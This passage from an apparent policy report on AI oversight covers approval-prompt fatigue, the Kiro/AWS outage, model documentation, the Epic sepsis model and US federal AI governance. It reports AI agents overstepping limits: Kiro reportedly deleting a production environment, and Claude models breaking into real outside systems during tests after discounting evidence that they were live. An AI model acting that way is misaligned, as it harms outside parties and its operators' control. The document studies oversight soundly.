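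Such experiments are an imperfect guide to AI oversight. A new employee decides once whether to join a retirement plan, and keeping the default takes no effort. But a developer who keeps a strict approval gate has to approve or reject actions repeatedly, sometimes hundreds of times a day.

### What users do with approval prompts

When Claude Code still asked for approval by default, many users switched to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent among those who had reached 750 sessions. Some of this difference may arise because people who dislike trusting an agent are less likely to keep using it for 750 sessions.

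Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not all the interruptions were oversight. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

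By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off all permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. When prompts appeared, users approved 97 per cent of them, up from the 93 per cent Anthropic reported in March.

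A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer should approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 89 per cent of cases. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

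These testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on her employer's systems. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since it reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because a model did the grading, and the people who choose manual approval may be doing different and riskier work.

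Independent evidence comes from code review, where a person examines a finished set of changes before a project accepts it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and average comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the study did not directly measure code quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which is more consistent with declining attention than with better code.

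Approval rates differ widely with what people are asked to judge. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often they catch danger, but it does suggest that they read plans. A plan is in ordinary language, arrives before the work begins and concerns something the user has an opinion about, while a command is one technical step among many.

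### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025 a default setting became part of an argument about blame. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, makes a coding agent called Kiro and uses it internally. That month an outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had caused it, and Amazon disputed the story. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both accounts, and Amazon published its own rebuttal:

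| Subject | Financial Times, citing Amazon employees | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | "User error", specifically misconfigured access controls |
| Role of AI | The agent had the same permissions as its operator | A coincidence, since any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem |
| Second person's approval | The engineers did not need it, although such changes would normally require it | Now mandatory for access to production, the live systems customers use |
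| Extent | A 13-hour interruption, and a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool | One service in one region, and the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The two accounts conflict less than either side suggests, except on the second outage. Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment, and a misconfigured role could have allowed the deletion. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that "by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action", and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

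The agent's role and the requirement that it ask before acting are separate controls. A broad role lets the agent delete more, but does not stop it from asking first. Either Kiro asked and somebody approved, or somebody had allowed it to act without asking. Amazon's statements leave this open. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests the second.

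Whether Kiro asked for approval makes little difference to who is blamed. If it asked, the engineer approved the deletion. If it did not, the engineer or someone else at Amazon had departed from the default. The safe default lets the supplier defend itself in either case, much as the certification standard does in Elish's account of the autopilot.

Amazon's answer is partly right, because a person who turns off a warning she understands is responsible for doing so, but it leaves out the people who set up the other controls. Permissions "broader than expected" imply that somebody expected narrower ones and had not checked. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget in *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production. Managers had also encouraged frequent use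 of the tool, with a target of 80 per cent weekly use and close tracking of adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. By Thompson's test, that pressure makes it hard for managers to plead ignorance.

Amazon introduced peer review afterwards, which shows that a control was available that could have stopped the deletion, though no single engineer could have imposed it on the organisation. The change does not prove that Kiro was at fault, since a well-run company learns from accidents of every kind. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access as well as a person's, and the value of the review depends on such details.

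Amazon described a later failure differently. After outages on its shopping site in March 2026, it said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. An approval gate on the agent would not have helped, because a person made the change. This time Amazon also said that "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have. Under that wording, the company is responsible for limiting the damage from an employee's mistake, and the same reasoning would apply to the role the engineer was using in December.

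Accepting the blame is more reasonable when one person controls every level. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation treated the live site as safe to delete and erased years of course data, which he later recovered. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He had set up the laptop, granted the permissions and chosen to let the agent act alone, whereas at Amazon those decisions probably belonged to several people.

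### Who owns a test environment

Laboratories face a similar question when they test their own models. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

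Anyone watching such a test expects to see attacks, so an attack on a real company can look like part of the exercise. The person supervising the model relies on whoever configured the network and may be unable to check the configuration from her screen. Unlike Amazon, Anthropic attributed the failure only partly to configuration. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Even with a better model, someone would need to be assigned to confirm before each test that the environment is closed. When several teams or companies contribute to a test, each can easily assume that another has checked.

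### Strict and permissive defaults

Asking people for approval more often can make them less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two safeguards for a coding agent, one that asks its user for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth routine request, the user is tired and approves a malicious action that she might have caught if she had been asked only five times.

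The figures from Anthropic's experiment give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The share of dangerous actions that a person stops is the share that the safeguard sends her multiplied by the share of those that she catches. If the safeguard sends her everything, she catches only about 5 per cent after many prompts, so she stops about 5 per cent of all dangerous actions. If a filter sends her only a few requests, which include 60 per cent of the dangerous ones, and she is fresh enough to catch 17 per cent of those, she stops about 10 per cent. At these catch rates, the filter does better as long as it sends her at least about 30 per cent of the dangerous actions. Real developers may be more alert than the testers, but a safeguard that stops only 5 or 10 per cent of dangerous actions is a poor one.

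Permissive defaults have a different weakness, which is that people have little reason to change them. Users loosen a strict gate because its prompts keep interrupting them, but a permissive one causes no inconvenience until something goes wrong. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking a person after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the user tends to hear about trouble that the classifier recognises. In the experiment, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and in real use no prompt would have alerted anyone to them.

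Responsibility does not clearly move to the supplier when its classifier approves actions in the user's place. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If a developer leaves auto mode on for such a change and loses a database, the supplier can point to that advice, and the developer may be blamed for keeping the default. Under the old default, blame fell on users who changed the setting.

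Firm limits avoid part of the dilemma because they do not depend on anyone's attention. An engineer whose role lacks permission to delete a production environment does not have to notice a request to delete it. A sandbox, a closed area in which an agent can work without asking, applies the same idea to a whole task. Anthropic has reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites this figure but warns that a sandbox protects people only if someone has configured it correctly. The cybersecurity tests show what can happen when a sandbox is misconfigured.

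People can still judge some things better than a classifier can. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had let through and found that it had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up old branches" knows whether she meant only the copies on her own computer or also the ones her colleagues share, but the classifier has to infer this. This supports asking people about the purpose and scope of a task, where they pay attention and have information the machine lacks. Machine checks and fixed limits can then handle the individual commands.

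The benefits office cannot automate its approvals in the same way, because a person must decide each refusal, but it could change what the caseworker has to judge. The tool could hold every claim with irregular earnings in a separate queue and require her to enter the claimant's usual monthly income before it displays a recommendation. Her experience prepares her to answer that question about the cleaner's work, and she would easily notice a large gap between her figure and the tool's. The IT manager might set this up in an afternoon if the product allows it, but he would first have to read the list of known errors in the supplier's manual.

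## What documentation tells an overseer and what it leaves out

The supplier's list of known errors reached the office in the manual, but not the caseworkers in their short guide. An AI system usually comes with several documents, which differ in author, reader and purpose:

| Document | Usual author | Intended reader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Supplier | The deploying organisation | Explain what the system is for, how well it works and how to oversee it |
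| Technical documentation | Supplier | Regulators and assessors | Demonstrate that the system meets legal requirements |
| Model card or system card | Developer of the model | Customers, researchers and the public | Summarise tests, risks and limitations |
| Impact assessment | Deployer | Its managers and regulators | Predict, before use, whom the system might harm |
| Public register entry | Public body | The public | Disclose that a tool exists and what it does |
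| Event log | The system, automatically | Auditors and investigators | Record what happened in each case |

None of these documents is written mainly for the caseworker. The instructions for use come closest, but somebody in the office still has to decide which parts to pass on to her.

### What Article 13 requires

The AI Act lists the contents of the instructions for a high-risk system in *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission. The examples in the right-hand column are invented for the benefits tool:

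| Required content | Possible entry for the benefits tool |
|---|---|
| Identity and contact details of the supplier | Whom to call about a suspected fault |
| Intended purpose | Recommending decisions on claims for housing support |
| Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | Accuracy falls when earnings vary from month to month |
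| Known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Caseworkers may approve refusals without opening the payslips |
| Where applicable, features that help explain an output and information for interpreting it | What the risk score measures |
| When appropriate, performance for specific groups | Error rates for claimants with several employers |
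| When appropriate, specifications for the input data | Twelve months of payslips instead of one |
| Changes the supplier planned at the initial assessment | A yearly recalibration of the score |
| Human oversight measures | An independent review of every refusal |
| Hardware needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | Updates every quarter |
| Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | How to export the history of a claim |

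A supplier must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so it may decide that one overall figure is enough. Suppose one claim in twenty involves irregular earnings, and the tool gets 20 per cent of those wrong but only 2 per cent of the others. The supplier can truthfully report an overall accuracy of about 97 per cent, and a caseworker who relies on that figure will trust the tool too much on claims with irregular earnings.

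The duty to describe known circumstances that may affect accuracy is not qualified in this way. A supplier that knows about the problem with irregular earnings must therefore mention it, although Article 13 does not expressly require the supplier to say how large the effect is.

### How the intended purpose becomes a boundary

Deployers will have to follow these instructions once the high-risk rules apply, so the supplier's description of what a system is for also helps determine who answers for a failure. Suppose the manual describes the benefits tool as intended for claimants "with a regular monthly income". If the office runs the cleaner's claim through the tool anyway and it is wrongly refused, the supplier can say the city did not follow the instructions. Without those five words, the same refusal by the same software looks more like a weakness the supplier failed to disclose.

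A supplier therefore has a reason to describe the purpose narrowly, but the Act's definition of intended purpose also covers advertising and sales materials. A company that markets a tool for all claimants will struggle to exclude some of them in the manual. The supplier must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and an office with one tool and one queue can be expected to put every claim through that tool.

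A narrow purpose can help a deployer that acts on it. The IT manager who reads the exclusion can send claims with irregular earnings straight to a caseworker. If nobody in the office reads it, the exclusion protects no claimants and affects only the later dispute over who is to blame.

### From model cards to transparency indexes

Researchers began proposing standard documents for AI well before the law required any. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested datasheets, which record how and why someone collected a dataset. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, which *MetaGAI* (2026) describes as structured summaries of a model's intended use, evaluation, performance and limitations.

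Developers adopted the format but often left out the parts an overseer most needs. *MetaGAI* cites a large 2024 analysis in which sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80 per cent had nothing on interpretability, or how a person can make sense of what a model does.

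The largest AI companies now publish system cards, which describe a model and can also cover the product around it. Workroom Productions (2026) counted six pages of assessment in the card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. The longer card contains far more evidence, including tests of honesty and evasion. But according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards focus on the model and omit the controls around it, such as access rights and log retention. Few developers keep updating their cards with failures that occur after release. A system card is usually the developer's own account, as tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out, so it can give the reasons for a release without proving that the decision was right.

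*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It scores 13 developers on 100 indicators covering the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. After scoring the companies, the researchers discussed the results with them.

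Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Some of the decline may come from a harder test, since the 2025 index changed the indicators and raised the standard for several. But companies also cooperated less, with 30 per cent of those contacted agreeing to submit reports, compared with 74 per cent the year before.

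Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. This matters to a buyer because a model may do well on questions it has already seen but worse on a city's claims. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after enforcement began in August, reports that researchers had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing.

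The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. They may score higher because their customers ask more questions, in which case buyers have some influence over what suppliers document.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined finished products, which are closer to what an overseer works with. The researchers ran no experiments on the agents, but used public information to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 AI agents as of the end of 2025. At least one other person reviewed every entry, and companies had four weeks to correct their own. Eight of the fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 fields across the 30 agents. Agents for business workflows had the most gaps, with 66 per cent of these fields empty, compared with 44 per cent for chat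 assistants. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card.

Staufer and colleagues also recorded how people can watch and stop the agents, and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others had no documented stop option even though they act autonomously, and on some business platforms the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions. Developers may describe a stop button only to customers, so a purchasing department comparing products from public information could not tell whether a product lacks one or just doesn't document it publicly.

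### The Epic Sepsis Model

Even a document with a precise accuracy figure can mislead the people who rely on it. The best-known example involves a sepsis prediction model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if staff recognise it early. The model calculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

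Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation. As Fierce Healthcare reported, they examined about 38,500 stays at the university's own hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of stays. At the threshold the hospitals used, the model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33 per cent. It nevertheless raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. For every 1,000 stays, that works out roughly as follows:

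| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

A nurse who answered each patient's first alert would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If she had assumed that patients without an alert didn't have sepsis, she would have missed about two-thirds of the patients who had it.

Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed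 over the definition and timing of sepsis. A hospital manager reading "0.83" would have needed to know how Epic defined and timed sepsis to see that the figure didn't show how well the model could alert a nurse before a clinician had acted.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team but not ordinary doctors and nurses. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic as saying that "each health system needs to set thresholds" to balance missed cases against false alarms. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and the model already missed two-thirds of cases at that setting. A higher threshold would have missed more. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Epic was right that different teams need different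 settings, but it also made the customer responsible for a weakness that no setting could remove.

Epic also denied that the model was secret. It said administrators could see the full formula on their own systems and customers could find accuracy measurements on its website for users. Even if both claims are true, a hospital would still have had to run its own study to learn how the model performed on its patients.

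Epic has since replaced the model. Version 2, released in November 2022, is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It outperformed the old version at every site, and this time the results were consistent with Epic's own figures, or better. They also varied a great deal:

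| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The last column reflects a limitation that Epic does disclose. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Those patients made up almost a third of Michigan's sepsis cases, and nurses there need to know that early scores are unreliable.

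The AUC also depends on whether researchers evaluate whole hospital stays or individual scores. In Michigan it was 0.82 for whole stays and 0.72 for individual scores, which are what a nurse sees. Both figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because staff were already receiving its alerts, and an alert can prompt the tests and treatment that later count as evidence of sepsis. The study was not designed to show whether the model saves lives.

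More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Who checks the supplier's figures

Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally, but many hospitals do not do this with their predictive tools. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey answered by 2,425 US hospitals, of which 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those that did, 79 per cent had models from the company that supplied their health records system, 61 per cent had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested for bias.

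Hospitals were more likely to test models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own. The others depend most on the supplier's documents and are the least able to notice when those documents don't fit their patients. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital that had tested one model once could probably have answered yes. By 2024 the share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen to 71 per cent, according to a federal data brief by ASTP (2025). Most hospitals evaluated at least some of their models, but fewer evaluated most or all of them. Three-quarters said that several bodies were accountable for evaluation, so the problem of many hands also applies to checking models.

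US regulators had tried to improve what suppliers disclose. From January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, its known risks, and how its developer had validated it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The HTI-5 rule, finalised in October 2026, removes the requirement. The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), sets effective dates at the end of December and on 1 January 2027.

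When the agency proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Perhaps few nurses opened a list of 31 items during a shift, but the people who choose a tool and set its threshold could have used it. A small hospital without data scientists had few other sources for this information. Unless suppliers keep providing it voluntarily, such a hospital will have to negotiate for it in its contract.

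### The UK register

A public register serves people outside the organisation. The UK government launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template and public repository for describing algorithmic tools, in November 2021. Publication later became mandatory for central government departments and certain public bodies attached to them. Government guidance only encourages other public bodies, such as city councils, to take part.

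Compliance was slow at first. The Open Government Partnership counted only 59 entries at one stage after the government introduced the mandate. It explained that departments had to search through large amounts of data to find their tools. The government then promised to publish a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government met this target by the end of the year, and that the register had 125 records by spring 2026.

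The target covered departments but not their associated public bodies, and it counted only tools that departments had already identified, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the tools in use is on the register. A department that has not noticed the summary button in its case-management software can meet the target without recording it.

An entry could still be valuable to someone like the cleaner. She might learn that a tool had assessed her claim, which organisation was responsible for the tool and what role people were supposed to play in the assessment. A journalist could then ask whether they had played that role. The caseworker would gain less, since she already knows that the tool exists.

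### Documents for someone with seven minutes

A regulator wants to know whether a system is acceptable across all its uses, while the caseworker has seven minutes to decide whether one recommendation is wrong. Reading a 200-page system card at two minutes a page would take her more than six hours, and it might not cover the claim on her screen.

Lawyers can also make a manual harder to use by listing every conceivable risk, because a supplier may be blamed for an omission but rarely for one warning too many. If the warning about irregular earnings is number 31 of 60, between a reminder to install updates and a note on browser settings, the supplier has disclosed the problem but the caseworker will probably miss it. Article 13 requires instructions to be both "concise" and "complete", and a cautious supplier will usually put completeness first.

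A better format would put each warning beside the claim it applies to. When payslips vary by more than a set amount, the screen could display one sentence: "The tool misjudges about one in five claims like this; check the usual monthly income." The supplier would need to measure that error rate, and the office would need to keep it up to date. Somebody would also have to limit the number of these messages so that the overseer keeps reading them.

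### What logs can establish afterwards

Manuals and cards describe how a system should behave or how it performed in tests, while a log records what it did in a particular case. For the cleaner's claim, a good log would contain the tool's version, the income figure it used, the score, what appeared on the screen and what the caseworker did next. A tribunal could then see that the tool had treated one month's double shifts as normal pay. The same records for hundreds of claims could show that the error was not visible on any caseworker's screen.

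Logs can also settle disputes between a supplier and a user. A complete record of prompts and permissions would show, for example, whether Kiro asked for approval before the Cost Explorer outage.

However, a log won't show what the caseworker understood, or whether anyone had told her about irregular earnings. To find that out, an investigator needs the training records and the version of the guide she had at the time. Logs also record some people's conduct more fully than others'. They may record the caseworker's click to the second, but not the meeting where the team manager set the daily target or the afternoon when the project manager shortened the guide. An investigator who relies on the log alone will find the person nearest to the failure, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Keeping dated records of purchasing decisions, settings and staffing would make it easier to find the others who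 contributed to the failure.

### Why suppliers withhold detail

Suppliers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. A competitor could copy a model from a detailed enough description, and an attacker could use details of its safeguards to get around them. People can also game a system once they know how it works. Britain's vehicle-testing agency uses an algorithm to decide which garages its inspectors should visit, and a dishonest garage could try to avoid a visit if it knew what lowers its risk rating. The UK register's exemptions cover commercial interests and the risk of people gaming a system, as well as safety and law enforcement.

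These reasons are stronger for withholding some kinds of information than others. To copy a model, a competitor needs its design, its training data or a great many of its outputs. Knowing the model's error rate for claimants with irregular earnings would help the competitor little. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a good deal and stay in business, although its position may not be typical. The security argument is strongest against publishing the details of a safeguard, and weaker against telling a customer that the safeguard often fails.

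A supplier can also disclose information without making it all public. It can give error rates to a deployer in confidence, show more to an independent auditor and publish only a summary. But the Michigan researchers complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". If every hospital must keep its results private, each one has to discover the same fault for itself. A contract can avoid this by letting customers share test results with one another and with regulators.

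Honest figures can also lose sales, which is a reason for leaving them out that suppliers are less likely to give. A company that reports a 20 per cent error rate for one group looks worse than a rival that never measured it. Buyers can reduce this disadvantage by requiring the same figures from every bidder.

The caseworkers' guide had a gap because nobody in the office had the job of checking what it left out, not because anyone was keeping the information secret.

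## How internal policy assigns roles, authority and resources

An internal policy could have assigned somebody to look for errors that repeat across claims. Laws and contracts impose duties on the city as a whole, and a policy divides those duties among people. The director's policy does little to divide them, and it gives nobody that job.

### The parts of a policy

A fuller policy would start with an inventory of the AI systems the organisation uses and what each one is for. Inventories mainly go wrong by leaving systems out, because staff list only what they think of as AI and overlook features such as the summary button in the case-management program. US federal agencies have had to report their uses of AI since the first Trump administration, yet Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that some offices are still unsure what to report and in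 how much detail.

Risk tiers sort the listed systems by the harm they could do, so that the strictest rules apply only where needed. The person who chooses the tier often has to do the extra work a high tier requires, which gives them a reason to choose a low one.

A named owner is responsible for one system for as long as the organisation uses it. Some policies name a department instead of a person, and others name whoever holds the administrator's password. In the benefits office, the password holder would be the IT manager, who knows little about housing claims and has no say over how many a caseworker must close each day.

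A review board approves the riskier systems before use and reviews them again after major changes. Its members mostly see what the owner submits. The project manager left the list of known errors out of the caseworkers' guide. If he also leaves it out of the submission, the board has no particular reason to ask for it.

An escalation route specifies whom a caseworker should contact when something looks wrong and how soon that person must reply. A route through the team manager is weak if reporting a problem would make the team miss its target. Authority to stop the system is also weak if the people who hold it are absent when trouble starts. If a steering group meets monthly and met yesterday, the office will handle about 2,500 more recommended refusals before the group meets again.

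Every policy also needs a procedure for exceptions, because following a rule sometimes does more harm than good. If an office must test each update before installing it, someone should be able to skip the test for an urgent security fix. But if the exception has no end date, the office may never run the test, and if the IT manager can approve his own exceptions, the rule hardly constrains him.

### Memorandum M-25-21

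In the US, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued as M-25-21, applies most of these parts to the whole federal civilian administration. Its companion, M-25-22, covers purchasing.

Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. An agency can give the post to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. The larger agencies also had to convene a governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The board includes people responsible for technology, budgets, law, privacy and civil rights. The chief AI officer both promotes the adoption of AI and oversees compliance with the rules on its risks, and these two jobs can conflict.

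Those rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and, when appropriate, appeal. The agency must also let users and the public send feedback where appropriate.

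The impact assessment needs two people besides its author. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system looks for gaps, and an official signs to accept the risk. The official must see the reviewer's comments but may sign even if the reviewer found gaps.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for every high-impact use, and had to discontinue any use that did not comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum has no procedure for extending the deadline, but it offers two other ways out. An agency can waive a practice, or it can determine that a use it would normally presume to be high-impact does not meet the definition:

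| | Waiver | "Not high-impact" determination |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief AI officer, who may not delegate the decision | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Grounds | The practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The use does not meet the definition |
| Effect | Removes one or more practices | Removes all of them |
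| Later checks | The chief AI officer must recertify it every year | The chief AI officer may revisit it at any time |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | On request |
| Publication | Public summary | Public summary |

A determination therefore removes more safeguards than a waiver and takes less effort. Some agencies have made waivers even harder to get. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. An official who wants to avoid the minimum practices has good reason to question the classification before requesting a waiver.

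### After the April 2026 deadline

The inventories for 2025 listed 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, more than double the 1,757 listed the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). When OMB published the combined list, FedScoop found that agencies differed widely in how many of their uses they called high-impact.

After the deadline passed, reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four other uses or returned them to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor reported one high-impact use, which complied, and said it had paused or discontinued any uses that did not meet the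 standards.

Other agencies had not shown that they met all the requirements. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency still had a deployed use that did not meet all the requirements, although the memorandum requires agencies to discontinue such uses. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not yet posted updates. Homeland Security posted its update in July, FedScoop later reported. The department's uses include an app that identifies people from photographs taken by immigration agents.

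FedScoop found that few agencies had a waiver in use. The Department of Energy used one to exempt a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the tool did not need that review because the department had classified it as not high-impact. In the same period, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a total of three uses from high-impact to not high-impact. According to FedScoop, Homeland Security had already relied heavily on such determinations in its January inventory.

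Some of these reclassifications may be correct, since two of the three concerned Microsoft's Copilot assistants, which staff can use for a great deal of routine office work. But the low number of waivers is not good evidence that agencies are following the rules, because an agency that reclassifies a use doesn't need a waiver for it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report their waivers alongside their inventories, though anyone checking compliance would learn more from the determinations.

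### When a reviewer removes the safeguards

The words "principal basis" leave the most room for interpretation. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), these include tools that evaluate individual applicants. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, that review justifies the decision, and the AI's output is not the principal basis for it.

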